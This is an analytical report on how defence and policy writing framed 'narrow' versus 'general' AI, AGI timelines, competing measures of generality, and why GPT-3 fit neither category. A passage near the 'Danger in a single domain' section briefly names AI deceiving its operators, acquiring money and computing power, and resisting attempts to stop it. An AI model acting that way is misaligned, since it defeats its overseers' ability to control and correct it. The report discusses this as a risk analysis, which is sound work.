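A ministry might approve a bomber in 2016, receive it in 2026 and retire it in 2056. By the "every task" line, there is an 11% chance that such machines will exist before the bomber enters service and a further 33% chance that they will arrive before it retires. With the other wording, the chance by retirement is still 18%. The same method gives about 57% by 2046 when applied to the medians that Müller and Bostrom reported for their less demanding standard.

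These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The researchers' actual curve was not straight, and it summarised opinions rather than measurements. The figures also don't give the chance of superintelligence. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' survey thought it only 10% likely that machines would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching the survey's standard. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* gives the results of a survey in which Etzioni asked senior AI researchers, all Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, directly about superintelligence. Nobody expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The most popular answer offers limited reassurance because it includes 26 years, when a submarine designed to last for 42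 years would still have 16 years to serve.

A one-in-three chance is enough reason to ask how easily engineers could replace a bomber's software, and whether the bomber would still be useful against an enemy with far better AI, though not enough to cancel it. Ord's more recent *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) describes a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't act as if it won't erupt just because the experts find that credible too. The town can't wait for certainty either, because that may come only with the eruption. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual as a common mistake.

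### How a scope statement becomes a reassurance

In philosophy, a speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as promising or warning. Defence authors performed three different speech acts, often close together, when they set general AI or superintelligence aside.

"We do not cover this" is a decision about scope. It may be a poor choice, but it can't be false, and it implies nothing about danger. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory slide is a pure example. "This is far off" is a forecast, which surveys or technical arguments can support and events can prove wrong. "This is not worth worrying about" is advice, and justifying it requires considering how likely the danger is, how bad it would be and whether anyone can usefully act on it now. JASON came close to giving this advice when it called claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed".

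Readers can mistake a report's scope statement for advice about what to fear. When a report says that it covers only narrow AI, and then that general AI is decades away, readers naturally take the second statement as the reason for the first. They then add an unstated premise, that a danger decades away needs no attention now, and conclude that they need not worry about general AI. Motherboard took this last step for its readers. Its article correctly reported JASON's view that human-like AI was at most a small part of what made AI relevant to the Pentagon's mission, but its headline said that AI "Won't Threaten Humanity".

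Many researchers did not accept the unstated premise. They thought people should work on the danger even though it was probably distant. In the survey that estimated a 50% chance of these machines within 45 years, the median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the machines' long-run outcome would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Among respondents, 48% wanted society to give higher priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted lower priority.

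The terms "near-term" and "long-term" made the premise easier to miss. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, points out that these terms sometimes describe the capabilities of AI systems and sometimes their effects on society. They can also reflect how certain or extreme those effects are. A present-day surveillance system could change how a country is governed for generations, so a near-term capability can have a long-term impact. An official who puts off "long-term issues" because advanced AI is far away may also put off dealing with that surveillance system.

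Some people also stood to gain from the reassurance. From the 1950s, tobacco companies encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to hold off regulation, and AI companies could use doubts about superintelligence in the same way. Academic researchers had a different motive. Britain's research council cut its funding for AI after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in 1973, so they had reason to fear that grand predictions would lead to disappointment and then to cuts. The Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI expressed that fear in its comment to the White House, which said that superintelligence was decades away and might never come, and warned that exaggerated beliefs about AI could end in a backlash against research.

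Groups that favoured light regulation sent comments too. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, said fears of rogue AI came from the mistaken idea that machines could become sentient. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. It cited OpenAI as evidence that private companies were already ahead on the serious issues.

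Having a motive for making a claim does not make the claim false, and the special interest group's point about disappointment was fair. Most sceptics seem to have meant what they said, and there was little sign in these years of an organised campaign like the tobacco industry's. Companies can also gain from warning about superintelligence, since this may make them look responsible enough to regulate themselves. But an official who reads that superintelligence is no concern of theirs should check whether the author has given evidence about the danger or has only explained what the report covers.

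## Is "narrow versus general" one distinction or several?

Defence writers from 2016 to 2022 used "narrow" and "general" as if a single property separated the two kinds of AI. In practice they relied on at least six properties, and they rarely indicated which one they meant:

- range of tasks: the CNAS primer called a system narrow if its expertise covered only one domain;
- level of skill: the Congressional Research Service required general AI to reach human-level intelligence;
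- ability to learn new tasks: the Pentagon office that sponsored the JASON study wanted machines that could acquire knowledge in a general way;
- pursuit of goals without instruction: General Shanahan described AGI as a "free-will agent";
- method: the White House subcommittee thought each narrow application needed methods of its own;
- date of arrival: the subcommittee also defined general AI as a "notional future" system.

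Defining general AI as a future system makes part of the argument circular. Every existing system then counts as narrow, whatever it can do, and nobody could discover that general AI had arrived.

JASON objected that the word "autonomy" confuses free will with automatic operation, but one page earlier it had itself combined two meanings in "AGI". It wrote that AGI research seeks machines capable of sustaining long-term goals and intent "or, more generally," of performing any intellectual task that a person can, a phrase it took from Wikipedia. The second ability is not a broader version of the first, because a machine could have either without the other. A machine might answer any question a person could but do nothing until asked. A program that trades one company's shares might pursue one goal for years and be useless for anything else. The panel said robot sentries were no step towards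 AGI because they could not set their own goals, but that is no evidence about how quickly machines were gaining range or skill.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rated four real systems from 0 to 5 on each of several properties. "Efficacy" is how much a system can affect its surroundings, with effects on the physical world counting for more than those inside a simulation. "Goal complexity" is how well a system can break a difficult goal into parts and balance them.

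| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is hard to dispute. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four, although it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 shares the highest rating for generality but has the lowest for autonomy. A profile can also change while the underlying model stays the same, for example when a company gives a chatbot access to a web browser.

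Prunkl and Whittlestone raised a similar objection to "near-term" and "long-term". An official who also uses "narrow" and "general" ends up with a single scale from narrow, near and mild to general, distant and extreme, although these properties can vary separately.

### The gap between the two definitions

Even if one keeps only range and skill, the definitions of "narrow" and "general" leave half of the possibilities without a name. Most of the documents defined "narrow" by range alone, as working in one task or domain, however well or badly. They defined "general" by both range and skill, as performing the full range of cognitive tasks at human level or above.

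| Range | Below human level | Human level or above |
|---|---|---|
| One task or domain | Narrow | Narrow |
| Many domains, but not all | No name | No name |
| Every cognitive domain | No name | General |

Suppose a program can draft letters, translate, write simple software and explain a medical leaflet, all a little worse than a competent professional. It works in too many domains to be narrow, but it falls short of the human skill required to be general. The paper could truthfully state that no existing system was general, but that alone would not imply that every existing system was narrow.

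The size of the gap depends on how skilled a system must be to count as "general", and people disagree about that too. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions. One, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. Another requires a machine to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

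The gap also weakens the timeline claim. In the surveys that put general AI decades away, respondents estimated when machines would match or beat people at nearly everything. A system can leave the "narrow" row long before that, so a ministry could not have used even an accurate forecast of general AI to work out how long its reports on narrow AI would keep covering the systems that mattered. Large language models soon made this a practical problem.

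CNAS came closest to avoiding the gap, because its looser definition of general AI did not require human-level skill. Under that definition, any system that isn't narrow is general, or at least on the way to it. But such a system might arrive much sooner than a machine that equals people at everything, and the surveys did not cover it. A writer who defines general AI loosely enough for the two terms to cover every system therefore can't also borrow the forecast of "decades".

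### Measuring how a system learns

Another way to judge generality is by how efficiently a system learns new tasks, rather than by how many it can do. Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google, argued for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He noted that engineers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building their own knowledge into the program or by giving it more training data. His example is a program that works much like a lookup table, finding the recorded situation most similar to each new one and repeating the response stored with it. With unlimited recordings, it could master any video game but would have almost no ability to handle anything unfamiliar.

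Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a set of tasks, allowing for its starting knowledge, the amount of practice it had and how far the tasks differ from that practice. His formal model separates a learning system from the "skill program" it produces for one task. In training, the task presents a situation, the skill program responds, and the task returns a score and other feedback, which the learning system uses to produce a better program. Evaluators then freeze the last program and test it on new situations. If two learning systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks their designers did not foresee, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

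DeepMind's AlphaZero shows why it is useful to separate a learning system from the skill programs it produces. The learning system is the algorithm that could learn chess, Go or shogi, and each trained version is a skill program for one game. The White House subcommittee did not make this distinction in its footnote on narrow AI.

In place of two categories, Chollet described degrees of generalisation:

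- none, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility;
- local, as in a classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs of the kind it trained on;
- broad, as in a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee;
- extreme, as in people, who can take on entirely new kinds of task.

He judged in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of the broad level. He also explained why people keep moving the boundary of AGI, a habit JASON had noticed. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. People assume that a chess program has the same ability, and they feel cheated when they find that it doesn't. He argued that critics who then say "that's not thinking" have a point, because the intelligence was in the engineers who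 wrote the program.

To test his idea, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. According to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models have nearly saturated the first version, and two successors have followed. But *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. By Chollet's definition, those systems differ greatly in intelligence.

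His measure is useful to researchers who want to know whether they are making progress, but less useful to a defence planner, because an opponent's system is no less dangerous if its makers needed a lot of resources to develop its skill.

### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether general capability has to belong to one machine. He started from what AI companies do, which is to develop systems that perform particular tasks, or "services". Most writers on superintelligence had instead imagined a mind that pursues its own goals.

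He argues that AI can automate the tasks that make up research and development, including the development of AI, and so speed up the creation of further AI systems. Eventually one of the available services is the development of new services, so when somebody needs a task done that no existing system can do, this service produces a system that can. In a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) said that "Automated service development is general intelligence". He argues that the whole collection of services can then do practically anything and keep improving, although no part of it needs to be a general agent or to modify itself.

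If Drexler is right, a ministry could inspect every one of a rival's systems, correctly find each one narrow, and still miss that the rival had general AI. O'Reilly objects that general intelligence depends on integrating abilities, but on Drexler's account the development service can do the integrating. Drexler still expected such services to create risks, by giving bad actors more power and making it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

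Drexler also argued that general agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services could provide. Since 2023, however, major technology and business organisations have accelerated their work on agents that run on a single broad model, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. This counts against his view of what people would choose to build, but not against his claim that a collection of specialised systems could be general.

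### A grid with two axes

The best-known attempt to improve the distinction between narrow and general AI came from a Google DeepMind team in November 2023. The team included Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses "narrow" and "general" only for the range of tasks a system can do. It grades skill separately, by comparing the system with adults who have the relevant skill.

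| Level | Skill | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None in 2023 |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
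| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None in 2023 (superintelligence) |

There is also a level 0, for things that aren't AI. A calculator is narrow non-AI, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, is general non-AI.

A general system's level is the lowest performance it reaches on most tasks, so the system may be much better at some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. They graded autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and noted that people might choose to give a very capable system little independence. The classification doesn't depend on consciousness, humanlike thought or the ability to do physical work.

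The grid gives the name "Emerging AGI" to a broad system with less than human skill, which the defence documents had left unnamed. This name could cause new confusion. From 2023, one official could say that AGI already existed in an emerging form and another, using the definition in the White House report, could say that AGI did not exist, and both would be telling the truth.

The weak point is the horizontal axis, which still has only two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed a series of levels: a single speciality (such as one game), related tasks, several different domains, a majority of human cognitive domains, and all of them. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues grade the minimum performance across tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the number and variety of tasks that a system masters. *Towards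 Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) made a smaller change, adding a middle column, "Broad", for systems that handle a diverse set of tasks across several domains. It placed language models somewhere between broad and general.

Morris and colleagues also left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must master. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people can't do everything either. Someone therefore has to choose the tests, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that benchmark selection, certification and future revision remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. A company trying to build AGI has an interest in where the thresholds are set. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the grid with a list of the cognitive abilities an AGI should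 match. It found that earlier efforts neither covered the full breadth of human cognition nor compared machines with people robustly.

### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the detail that the grid lacks, through a ten-part score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Honglak Lee, a co-author, had briefed the JASON panel.

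The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing which test results tend to go together. Each ability is worth 10 points and divides into smaller ones. General knowledge, for example, has 2 points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. To test common sense, an examiner might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete.

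| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

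GPT-5's scores on individual abilities are more informative than its total score. It had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which would be an extraordinary combination in a person. Developers worked around the memory weakness by giving the model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase to reread for each task. Hendrycks and colleagues called such workarounds "capability contortions" and warned that people could mistake them for real breadth.

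Critics mostly objected to the arithmetic. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, pointed out that a system with 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories would earn 9 points from those two abilities, as if one could make up for the other. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objected to a plain average because exceptional performance in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. But a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero and hide all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that the total could mislead and recommended publishing the whole profile.

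The tests are also limited for security purposes because they cover only what a well-educated person can do. A system gets no extra credit for being far better than any human at one of them.

### Defining AI by its effects

Other definitions are based on AI's effects on the world rather than its abilities. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Anthropic has used the term in its mission statement. OpenAI's charter combines effects with abilities, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

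These definitions suit a ministry because it cares about consequences and does not need to settle what intelligence is. A set of specialised services like those Drexler described could be transformative, and so could a system that was brilliant at science but very poor at conversation. But effects depend on much besides the technology. Morris and colleagues objected that a system might be able to do valuable work but never do it, for legal, ethical or social reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. The main difficulty for planners is that by the time anyone can confirm that AI has had the effects of an industrial revolution, it is too late to prepare for them.

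### In defence of the simple pair

All these schemes are harder to teach than "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, with six levels each, allow 1,296 profiles. A colonel with ten minutes to learn about AI needs something simpler. The CNAS primer defined both terms in one sentence and could then use "narrow" to give a practical warning.

The label "narrow" was also correct. Morris and colleagues place the famous systems of 2016 and earlier, such as Deep Blue, Watson, Siri and AlphaGo, in the narrow column of their grid. Chollet considered a binary division unsound, but agreed that AI's successes up to 2019 had been in special-purpose systems.

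This justifies calling those systems "narrow", but it doesn't justify treating "narrow" and "general" as the only two possibilities. Adding one more word, such as "broad", would have made it clear that a system could stop being narrow without matching human abilities.

### Whether any intelligence is fully general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence itself to be specialised. If even people lack general intelligence, the category "general AI" is empty.

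Chollet's reasoning for this view starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, and every string is equally likely. Whatever digits came before, the next is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every program will be right half the time on average. A method can do better only if the problems have patterns that fit its built-in assumptions.

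The assumptions people bring to problems suit the surroundings they live in. People are very good at finding a short route between a few points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They handle shapes in two dimensions well, in three less well and in four hardly at all. Chollet compared intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, which is a remarkable range of activities, but could not survive on the surface of Venus.

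Defence writers, however, never needed intelligence to be general in this absolute sense. They compared machines with people across the tasks that people do, and the work of an army, a laboratory or an intelligence agency consists of such tasks. Chollet himself used "generality" only for the human range, and thought engineers might build systems that surpassed people within that range or beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise uses AGI for roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks, and treats intelligence as a continuum on which the exact threshold matters little. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models are. LeCun's objection is a good reason not to imagine a machine that can do anything, but it doesn't give a ministry reason to worry less about one that can do what its own staff do.

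### Danger in a single domain

Generality is also a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. AlphaFold can only predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and it does so better than the world's top scientists. It is a useful scientific tool, but an equally narrow system could be just as superhuman at something hazardous.

Hendrycks and colleagues named two such possibilities, either of which could arrive before AGI. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, banks or defence networks. These abilities would add little to a system's score on their own AGI measure, which gives all of science 2 points out of 100. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concluded that governments should track expert-level virology, sophisticated cyberattack and fully autonomous AI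 research rather than wait for AI to cross some threshold called AGI. A system might threaten national security but not qualify as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car.

The order in which a broad system gains its abilities also matters. Morris and colleagues warned that strong knowledge of chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning could be a dangerous combination in one system. Rating the system at a single overall level would not reveal that combination.

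Breadth makes one kind of danger more likely, because a system would need many abilities at once to deceive its operators, get hold of money and computers, and resist attempts to stop it. Morris and colleagues accordingly expected extreme risks from AI acting against people's wishes mainly at their two highest general levels, and thought that the risks from narrow and less capable systems would come more from what people did with them. Reports that left out general AI therefore left out most of the danger that Hawking and Bostrom had described. Their scope could still include AI that could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, because such a system could be narrow by the reports' own definition.

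## Why did large language models fit neither category?

Large language models worked in too many domains to count as narrow AI, but the early ones made too many mistakes to count as general AI. They fit neither definition because of how engineers trained them. A vision system of 2016 learned one job from one set of labelled examples, whereas a language model learns to continue any text, and people can write many jobs as text to continue.

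### One data set for each task

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-2, described existing AI systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Defence writers described the same systems in much the same way, but Radford and colleagues suspected that the training method was largely responsible, because training only on examples of one task did not require a system to learn anything else.

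The obvious remedy was to train one system on several tasks at once. The two most ambitious attempts with language had covered only 10 and 17 combinations of data set and goal. Machine learning systems typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well, so one meant to generalise across tasks might need as many tasks, each with its own data set. Radford and colleagues thought it would be very hard to produce that many by hand.

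By 2020 many researchers had adopted a compromise. They trained a network on a large amount of ordinary text and then "fine-tuned" it, or trained it further on labelled examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, pointed out that fine-tuning still took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. For some useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story, nobody had that many examples or an easy way to produce them.

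### How predicting text teaches other tasks

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text. GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ:

*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

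Training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, much as in the recurrent networks that JASON described in 2017. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, a newer design that can relate each token directly to earlier ones.

Much of the text on the web contains small demonstrations of tasks. Radford and colleagues found a web page that quoted a man who hated the word "perfume" and thought it sounded better in French. The next word was "parfum". A model can predict that word reliably only if it has learned some French. Similarly, it must learn geography to predict the end of a sentence about a capital city, and arithmetic to predict the last line of a worked sum.

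"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, argued that a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict translations as well as possible, because a translated sentence on a web page is simply more text to predict. Real training falls short of perfect prediction, and in early experiments models learned tasks much more slowly this way than from labelled examples. OpenAI compensated with larger models and more text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered copy of the web.

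The user of a language model chooses the task after training, by writing a prompt. A conventional system estimates *p*(output | input), with the task fixed in advance. A language model in effect estimates *p*(output | input, task), and the description of the task is part of the text it reads. Without changing GPT-3's weights, Brown and colleagues tested it with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one worked example ("one-shot") and with as many examples as would fit, usually 10 to 100 ("few-shot").

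LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows how examples in the prompt affect accuracy. GPT-2 often gave a word that sensibly continued the sentence but did not end it, since nothing in the text indicated that only one word was missing. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put completed ones first. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76% to 86% with several examples but fell to 72.5% with one, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern.

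It was unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. This matters for a definition of intelligence like Chollet's, which depends on learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training. But it also learned to remove stray punctuation that researchers had scattered through a word, succeeding 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. The researchers thought the training text was unlikely to contain puzzles like these, so the model had probably learned the task from the prompt.

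A model that has only learned to continue text is awkward to use. Given a question, it may produce a list of similar questions, because web pages contain such lists. OpenAI therefore added another stage of training before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. People wrote good responses to instructions and ranked alternative responses from the model, and the company adjusted the model's weights to favour the kind they preferred. Brown and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that models could learn from human judgements. The extra stage made the model far easier for ordinary people to use, although most of its knowledge still came from predicting text.

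### Results from 2019 to 2022

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are obsolete, but their results show when language models stopped fitting the old categories. The table compares the two models on the same tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a perplexity of 20 means the uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely words. GPT-3's prompts included worked examples for every row but the first, while GPT-2's included them only for the factual questions.

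| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on newspaper text (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63% | 86% |
| Questions about a text (CoQA, out of 100) | 55 | 85 |
| Factual questions from memory (Natural Questions) | 4% | 30% |

GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, which matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on the test's own 127,000 examples. GPT-3 scored 85, a few points below human performance. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while BERT-Large, a smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, scored 69.0. But the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0, so a specialised system was still clearly better when there was enough data to build one.

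GPT-3's arithmetic was a greater surprise. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80% of the time, but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right. It had not simply memorised the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion weights, got two-digit sums right only about half the time. Prediction had improved smoothly as the researchers used more computing power, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. But they could not tell from this trend when a model would become able to add. An official who had tested the 13-billion-weight model would have had a poor idea of what GPT-3 could do.

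A programming error left parts of several tests in GPT-3's training data, which made some of its scores less reliable than they looked. Retraining would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues retested the model on only the questions they knew were not in the training data. Most scores hardly changed, but they flagged two that the overlap might have raised.

DeepMind extended the idea beyond text. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network trained on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The engineers turned all the data into sequences of tokens, so the network predicted button presses and the forces on a robot's joints in the same way that it predicted words.

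Gato and GPT-3 were broad for different reasons. Gato's engineers chose its 604 tasks and trained it on all of them, so it was closer to the old method on a much larger scale. GPT-3's engineers never listed its tasks, and users were still discovering new ones after its release, which made it much harder for an outsider to describe what the system was for.

### GPT-3 and the four definitions

The National Science and Technology Council defined narrow AI in 2016 as AI for specific application areas and gave language translation as an example. GPT-3 could translate, but also answer trivia questions, add numbers and write a short news story. The council had added that each application seemed to need its own methods, but GPT-3 needed only a different prompt. Researchers at the 2016 workshops had suggested watching for a single method that could do work that previously required several, and GPT-3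 met that milestone within four years.

GPT-3 was still far from meeting the council's definition of general AI, which required a system to be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance, when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and it couldn't spell words backwards.

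JASON contrasted AI "oriented around specific tasks" with AGI, the pursuit of machines that could perform any task a human might do. GPT-3 had no specific task, but it could only produce text, so it could not do everything a person does. JASON's second criterion for AGI was autonomy, which the panel equated with "the ability to set independent goals or intent" in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. GPT-3 did nothing until someone gave it a prompt. More training might have corrected its errors without giving it goals of its own, so a much better model could have failed to meet JASON's definition of AGI just as clearly.

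The Congressional Research Service explained in 2019 that a machine learning system builds a statistical model during training "to accomplish the specified task". But users gave GPT-3 its task only after training. The Service defined general AI as needing human-level intelligence across "a broad range of tasks", though not necessarily all tasks. GPT-3 met part of this standard. It correctly answered 65% of analogy questions from American college entrance exams, whereas the average applicant answered 57%. But on a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions, it scored 79%, compared with 96% for people.

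By CNAS's looser definition, a general system need only apply its expertise beyond a single domain, so GPT-3 was arguably general already.

| Source of the definition | Why GPT-3 was not narrow | Was it general? |
|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council | It worked in many application areas | No, it failed at many cognitive tasks |
| JASON | It did tasks that nobody had trained it for | No, it had no body and no goals of its own |
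| Congressional Research Service | It learned before anyone specified a task | Partly, at human level on some tasks |
| CNAS | It drew on many fields, though only in text | Arguably yes |

GPT-3 was trained to do one thing, predict text, but one can infer very little from that about what the system could be used for. A civil servant who deals only with documents also works in one medium, yet nobody would call all the work of the civil service a single task. A more convincing argument for calling GPT-3 narrow is that it had no experience of video or the physical world. Brown and colleagues acknowledged this, and they expected text prediction on its own to reach its limits. One could fairly have called language a single, very large domain in 2020, but after Gato even that argument no longer covered every existing system.

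### Text generators

Before ChatGPT, security analysts mostly discussed language models as text generators that could be used for propaganda and fraud. OpenAI encouraged this view by doing its own research on the danger. Brown and colleagues gave groups of about 80 Americans a mix of real news articles and model-written articles of about 200 words. Participants correctly identified the origin of GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing and 86% for articles by a deliberately bad model.

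The company also monitored forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud, and found no successful use of language models since GPT-2. Professional threat analysts told it that state-backed groups probably had little reason to invest in them yet. A propaganda bot that wrote nonsense 1% of the time still needed a person to check its output, which limited how far an operation could grow. The researchers expected later models to be reliable enough to no longer need that checking.

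*Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), by Ben Buchanan and others at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported the most thorough tests. The researchers tried GPT-3 on six disinformation tasks, including writing many short messages on one theme, rewriting news stories with a new slant and writing posts aimed at particular groups. In one experiment, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by people. The paper concluded that a person working with the model could do far more than the model alone.

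This research was useful and addressed a real threat. But "disinformation" was too narrow a category for a system that could also write computer code and do arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had warned that malicious users often put language models to purposes their designers never intended. An analyst who took that seriously would have needed to examine everything the model could do, including abilities unrelated to propaganda.

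Other readers noticed the breadth. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, called GPT-3's performance on tasks it had not explicitly trained for "surprising behavior" and noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected still larger models to become better at learning new skills from a few examples. Neither publication used the word "narrow" to explain these abilities. By contrast, Ilachinski had told defence readers in October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, that existing AI was narrow.

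### After ChatGPT

In a January 2020 factsheet for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, Santus, Christin and Jayaram (2020) wrote that current AI applications were narrow, "meaning they are designed to carry out one task". Their examples were stock trading, playing chess and responding to consumer complaints. This was a reasonable summary at the time, since GPT-3 did not yet exist.

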